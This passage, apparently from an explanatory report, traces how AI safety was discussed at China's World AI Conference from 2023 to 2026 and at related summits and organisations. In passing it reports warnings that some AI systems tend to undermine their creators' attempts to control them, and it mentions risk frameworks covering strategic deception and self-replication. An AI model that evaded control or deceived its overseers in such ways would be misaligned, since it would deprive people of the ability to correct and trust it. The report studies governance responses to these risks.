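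Jianwei Zhang's plenary talk might have been an exception. Its Chinese title uses the standard term for AGI, 通用人工智能, but no transcript appears to be public. Zhang also led a panel on the future of humanoid robots, according to Crossmodal Learning, the research project that announced the talk. This makes it somewhat more likely that he had the safety of robots in mind.

### The talks that reached 30,000 viewers

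The strongest claim that WAIC 2023 included work on AI safety in the Western sense comes from CAIS. In its review of 2023, CAIS says that it took part in the conference and "facilitated talks on AI safety that reached more than 30,000 viewers". It gives no title, host, date or speakers, and no known Chinese or English report supplies them. At least two known sessions had suitable subjects, though nothing connects CAIS with either: the 7 July forum on AGI's opportunities and risks, and Tongji University's forum on the ethical, legal and governance risks of AI.

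There is no particular reason to doubt that the talks took place, since CAIS had published its extinction statement five weeks earlier, with several Chinese signatories, and could easily have found speakers. But "facilitated" could mean anything from organising a whole session to putting a speaker in touch with a host. CAIS published the figure in a newsletter that asked for donations, so it had a reason to choose the most impressive number available.

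The word "viewers" suggests an online broadcast. Such counts usually record how many people, accounts or devices opened a stream, and sometimes how many times they did so. They do not show how long anyone watched, or whether the audience included researchers and officials. In the same newsletter, CAIS says that roughly 300 researchers came to each of the social events on safety it helped to organise at ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences. That is about a hundredth of the Shanghai figure, but it counts researchers who made the effort to attend.

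China Daily reports more than 250 million online views for WAIC's 2020 edition, which the organisers held as a "cloud summit" during the pandemic. That is about 8,000 times the CAIS figure. The comparison is rough, because 2020 was an unusual year and one person can account for many views, but it suggests that 30,000 viewers would not have made the talks a major event by the conference's standards.

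### Concordia AI's judgement of the year

Concordia AI's accounts of 2023 give no sign of a serious discussion of AI safety in Shanghai, though the organization was well placed to notice one. The first issue of its newsletter, published in August, covered the previous three months. It included Robin Li's speech in May and the Beijing forum in June but not WAIC, which fell in the middle of that period.

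Concordia AI's report on AI safety in China, published in October 2023 and about 160 pages long, surveyed regulation, technical research, expert opinion and company practices. Its summary says that frontier AI risk had become a common topic of debate in China in 2023, and names the Zhongguancun Forum and the BAAI conference as events with in-depth discussions. The same paragraph names WAIC as one of the two top conferences where the subject had been missing in earlier years, so Concordia AI evidently had WAIC in mind but did not list it among the events where this had changed.

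The newsletter's standard for inclusion may not have been very high, either, since its report from Zhongguancun consists of Li's short warning about loss of control. If a Chinese executive or scientist had given a comparable warning prominently at WAIC, Concordia AI would probably have mentioned it. Musk's warning was prominent, but it was of limited use in a survey of Chinese experts' views.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this omission. First, Concordia AI co-hosted the Beijing forum, so it knew that event best and had an interest in presenting it as important. Sixth Tone also singled out the Beijing conference, but its article draws on Concordia AI's work and is not fully independent confirmation. Second, the omission depends on how the subject is defined. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), the next edition of Concordia AI's report, covers the most capable general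 models and narrow systems with dangerous uses, such as bioengineering. It leaves out most AI security, including data security. The trustworthy AI forums at WAIC were largely about data, privacy and fairness, so they would have fallen outside this scope regardless of their quality.

CAIS and Concordia AI can both be right. Most likely, CAIS helped with a few introductory talks that had a decent online audience but few prominent Chinese speakers, and Concordia AI either did not hear of the talks or did not think them important enough to include.

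Concordia AI's view was influential abroad. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, gave the October report to other participants at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the organisation briefed more than a dozen institutions on it, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind. Foreign readers who learned about the Chinese debate from its summary would have read about the two Beijing events but not the talks in Shanghai. In December, Concordia AI described a forum organised by Tsinghua and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology as arguably China's most significant AI conference focused on governance. It had also chaired a session there, with Zhang Bo among the guests.

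The lack of a record for the CAIS talks contrasts with the next WAIC, where Concordia AI held its own forum on frontier AI safety and published the speakers' names, summaries of their arguments and video recordings (Concordia AI, 2024). Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) described a session at the 2025 conference as WAIC's first plenary focused on AI safety. If that is correct, Jianwei Zhang's 2023 talk was at most part of a plenary on another subject, which is consistent with the two plenary themes in the official programme.

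## What followed, from July 2023 to 2026

Later in July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI, where the Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, said more about controlling the technology than had appeared in the WAIC programme. Zhang called safety "the bottom line that must be upheld" and asked for risk warnings, testing and human control, so that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". According to Concordia AI, he also repeated China's usual complaint that a "certain developed country" obstructs other countries' technological development. Zeng Yi, who had signed the extinction statement in May, addressed the same meeting as an expert. He said that people had not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that solving this might take decades. He proposed a Security Council working group on the dangers of AI.

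Zhang's reference to a stop button seems to express concern about loss of control, though it could equally apply to a malfunctioning weapon. His speech put a position on record but did not oblige any government to act. The steps that followed in the autumn were only slightly firmer.

### From the Global AI Governance Initiative to Bletchley

On 18 October Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit on China's overseas development programme. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* called it the most comprehensive document on international AI governance that China had published. Much of it is about national sovereignty, equal rights to develop AI, privacy and discrimination. On safety, China supported testing based on risk levels and wanted developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It also supported talks within the UN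 on an international institution to govern AI. These were principles for every country, and China did not promise to test any particular model or let anyone inspect one.

That month, scientists from China, the West and elsewhere held the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened it with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award. Their joint statement was much more demanding than the Chinese initiative. They wanted governments to register models above a certain capability, require outside audits, and agree on red lines that would require the termination of any system that crossed one. They also asked leading developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research money on safety and governance. Agreement was easier because the signatories could not commit a government.

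Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, and signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not. The Chinese government, and not just Chinese scientists, had now endorsed a statement about catastrophic risk from frontier AI. It committed itself to little beyond supporting an international network of safety research and continuing discussions.

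Britain and the United States also used the summit to announce the first government AI safety institutes. The announcements made some leading Chinese experts want a Chinese counterpart, according to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study that draws on dozens of interviews.

China then issued a joint statement with France on AI governance and opened talks with the United States, and the two governments met in Geneva in 2024. The meeting went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

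### The later editions of WAIC

The 2023 edition is easiest to compare with its successors on who opened them, what they held on safety and what they issued.

| Edition | Most senior Chinese speaker at the opening | Sessions on AI safety | Main governance documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nobody as senior as the premier | Forums on governance, ethics and trustworthy AI; no safety plenary | White papers, ethical guidelines, a risk framework and a draft voluntary convention |
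| 2024 | Premier Li Qiang | A main forum on global AI governance; Concordia AI's frontier safety forum | Shanghai Declaration |
| 2025 | Premier Li Qiang | First plenary focused on safety | Global AI Governance Action Plan; revised company commitments |
| 2026 | President Xi Jinping | Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum; closed-door dialogue on frontier safety | Founding agreement of an international organisation, signed the day before; two government initiatives |

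WAIC changed most in 2024, when Premier Li Qiang became the first official of his rank to attend and China added a ministerial meeting with other countries. The Shanghai party secretary, Chen Jining, announced the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, whose headings include "promoting AI development" and "maintaining AI safety". The declaration was a government-backed statement of aims, whereas the 2023 documents had come mostly from universities, companies and research institutes.

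Speakers also talked about AI differently in 2024. Concordia AI's forum on 5 July brought Ya-Qin Zhang and Bengio to Shanghai to discuss frontier AI. Yao had talked about robots at the 2023 opening ceremony. At the 2024 ceremony, he compared advanced AI to a new species many times more powerful than people and warned, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) organized the 2025 safety plenary. This coalition of institutions had introduced itself in Paris that February as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. At the plenary, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, one of WAIC's hosts, confirmed that the government had supported CnAISDA's creation. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, which had brought its white paper on trustworthy AI to the 2023 conference, warned that people could misuse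 advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Elsewhere at the 2025 conference, the scientist Zheng Nanning said that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond people's ability to predict or control it. Concordia AI thought this significant because Zheng had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24 most senior officials, on AI in April. The fourth IDAIS meeting also took place in Shanghai that week. Its "Shanghai Consensus" warned that some systems already show a tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

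The 2025 Action Plan has 13 proposals, including shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests, a framework for sharing information about threats, and guidelines for open-source developers. These are much more specific than anything on the 2023 list. But the organisers issued the plan in the conference's name and did not identify a government body to carry it out. Of the more than 100 forums in 2025, Concordia AI counted 16 on AI safety and governance, compared with 15 in 2024. There seems to be no comparable count for 2023.

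Li Qiang also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in 2025, and its founding became the main event of the next conference. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. The members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan but no major Western democracy. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), WAICO's purpose is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

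Xi opened the conference the next day. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and for governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's forum on the speech, noted that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. He had used the term in January about future technologies in general. Arcesati was not sure he meant misaligned AI as safety researchers use the term.

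Xi's specific promises had little to do with safety. In *Full text*, Xi (2026) offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with six regional and international groups, and access to an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. People will be able to check whether China keeps these promises, but checking whether it has refined its measures against loss of control would be much harder because Xi did not specify any.

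The rest of the 2026 programme was more technical. At Concordia AI's Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum, Bengio, Alondra Nelson and several Chinese experts spoke on subjects including open models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening on frontier safety and critical infrastructure. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes a discussion of evaluation, standards and cooperation. Brian Tse told Sixth Tone that he had noticed more discussion in China of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, especially of the threats from frontier models.

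### Did the 2023 edition prefigure this?

Several of the people and organizations involved in 2023 remained involved later. Yao and David Patterson spoke at WAIC in both 2023 and 2025, when Patterson appeared at the safety plenary. CAICT was behind the trustworthy AI documents of 2023 and the company commitments of 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory joined a modest proposal on trustworthy AI in 2023. In 2025, it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, strategic deception and self-replication, and the laboratory tested 18 models against the framework's warning signs. Dan Hendrycks, executive director of the Center for AI Safety, which had helped arrange talks in 2023, signed the Shanghai Consensus.

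Others also later argued for open source, as Yann LeCun had at the 2023 opening. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and CnAISDA's best-known advocate, said in 2025 that open models may be easier to misuse but that their transparency makes problems easier to find. Xi encouraged open source in his 2026 speech.

None of this shows that the 2023 edition caused anything. China has fairly few prominent AI scientists and institutes, and most of them would appear at any large conference in the country. Yao, for example, had discussed an AGI arms race in Beijing a month before WAIC 2023, and he co-convened the Ditchley meeting three months after it. When he gave his warning in Shanghai in 2024, he had already been making the argument elsewhere for a year, though WAIC gave him a larger audience.

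The themes are also older than the 2023 conference. Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, quotes Xi's letter to the first WAIC in 2018, in which he already mentioned security, ethics and governance and said that countries would have to work on them together. The science ministry's ethical norms of 2021 called for keeping AI under human control, so Chinese officials need not have taken the phrase from the 2023 conference.

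Singer and colleagues give the most detailed explanation of how CnAISDA came about, and they do not include the 2023 WAIC in it. They start with a small group of worried Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, then cover the extinction statement, the Ditchley meeting and Bletchley. Next is a panel at the Beijing academy's conference in June 2024, where Chinese participants responded warmly when Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese safety institute. A month later, the party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and the coalition was a way to avoid choosing among them.

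Britain's invitation to Bletchley explains the institute well, because it exposed Chinese officials and scientists to the model they later adapted. It explains the Global AI Governance Initiative less well. Xi announced the initiative two weeks before the summit, and China may have wanted its own position on record before attending. But the initiative covers many subjects that were not on Britain's agenda, and Zhang had made some of the same points at the UN in July.

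The central government's diplomacy is the more natural explanation for WAICO. In his 2026 speech, Xi traced the organisation back to his 2023 initiative, through a UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity and several later Chinese plans. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called WAICO a "natural development" of the initiative. Neither mentioned WAIC 2023, but this does not prove much, because Xi had an obvious reason to credit his own proposal and Guterres, as a guest, had an obvious reason to agree. The similarity in substance is more persuasive. WAICO is mostly about capacity and access for developing countries, which was a large part of the initiative and a small part of the 2023 conference.

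These explanations fit together reasonably well. Scientists who had met abroad supplied most of the ideas about frontier risk and learned from Bletchley what kind of institution to ask for, and the central government decided how much prominence to give them. The Shanghai conference was an available venue. Since at least 2019 the city had planned to use it to attract resources from around the world, and central ministries were among its hosts. Both facts predate July 2023, and they help to explain why China founded WAICO there and not at, say, the research-focused conference in Beijing. If Shanghai had cancelled the 2023 edition, the premier could still have opened the next one, and the scientists would still have had Ditchley and Bletchley.

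### Concern about catastrophe or a bid for influence

Singer and colleagues think Yao, Fu Ying and the other experts behind CnAISDA are genuinely worried about catastrophic risk. They think the government probably supports CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions.

Their best evidence is that in mid-2025 CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget that they could identify, while the British institute had more than 100 staff and a budget of £50 million a year. CnAISDA did not test models, although some of its members did, and its website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The difference may be significant, but translators often change word order. The lack of an identifiable budget is harder to explain if the aim was to make Chinese models safer.

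However, the association's founding document also proposed early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". China did not need to go that far to get a seat at a summit, since France and India had announced institutes by February 2025 without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. In April 2025, a Politburo study session produced an official warning of unprecedented risks and called for the same monitoring, warning and emergency response that Xi called for in Shanghai in 2026. A government interested only in foreign audiences would have less reason to discuss these risks among its own leaders.

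Observers of the 2026 conference still disagreed about AI safety in China. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues), Alvin Wang Graylin writes that loss of control was "largely absent from lab priorities" and that regulators were mostly concerned with political content. Chinese developers treated safety as compliance, and some argued that American chip restrictions left them with too little computing power for testing. In the same publication, Paul Triolo sees a major evolution in thinking since 2025, considers Xi's remarks groundbreaking, and describes a growing network of institutes able to evaluate frontier models.

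The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Graylin is describing companies and regulators, and Triolo mainly the specialist institutes. Graylin also grants that some of those institutes were paying more attention to loss of control. Triolo concedes that there is little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory can legally demand access to other developers' models before release. China now had people who could find a dangerous capability, but it was unclear whether they could make a company act on what they found.

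WAICO is better evidence of a bid for influence. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, sees it as a way to compete with the United States over global governance and to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. The advocacy group Human Rights in China worries that political restrictions in Chinese models could spread with it (HRIC (2026)). Seeking influence does not rule out concern about safety. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group suggested that Chinese leaders took safety less seriously while their models lagged, and now have more reason to take it seriously because the models are more capable and foreign customers care about safety. If Lu is right, ambition is one cause of the concern, and outsiders will have difficulty separating the two.

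Company behaviour should be a better test than speeches. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary commitments on matters such as safety teams, testing and transparency. The 2025 revision added international engagement and the prevention of risks in "frontier fields", without defining those risks. Concordia AI counted five new signatories, which would bring the total to 22. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up to the Carnegie study with the same authors, reports that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. The two accounts may differ because Concordia AI added new names to the original list, while the article covered only companies that endorsed the revised text.

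Chinese AI companies had a poor record of meeting their safety commitments in 2025. Three of them, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had signed the international commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, under which developers were to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for action. None of the three had fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers. Compliance was also patchy among companies elsewhere. For the domestic commitments, CAICT published summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found too generic to show what individual companies were doing.

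Safety activity appeared to increase in 2026. Concordia AI's briefings that autumn covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi. In May, Concordia AI had reported from its own tests of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This matches Graylin's advice that foreign governments propose cooperation against criminals and terrorists who use AI, because proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress.

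During Xi's visit in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next round of talks due in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. This agreement is more practical than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. But on 17 November the talks were still pending, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
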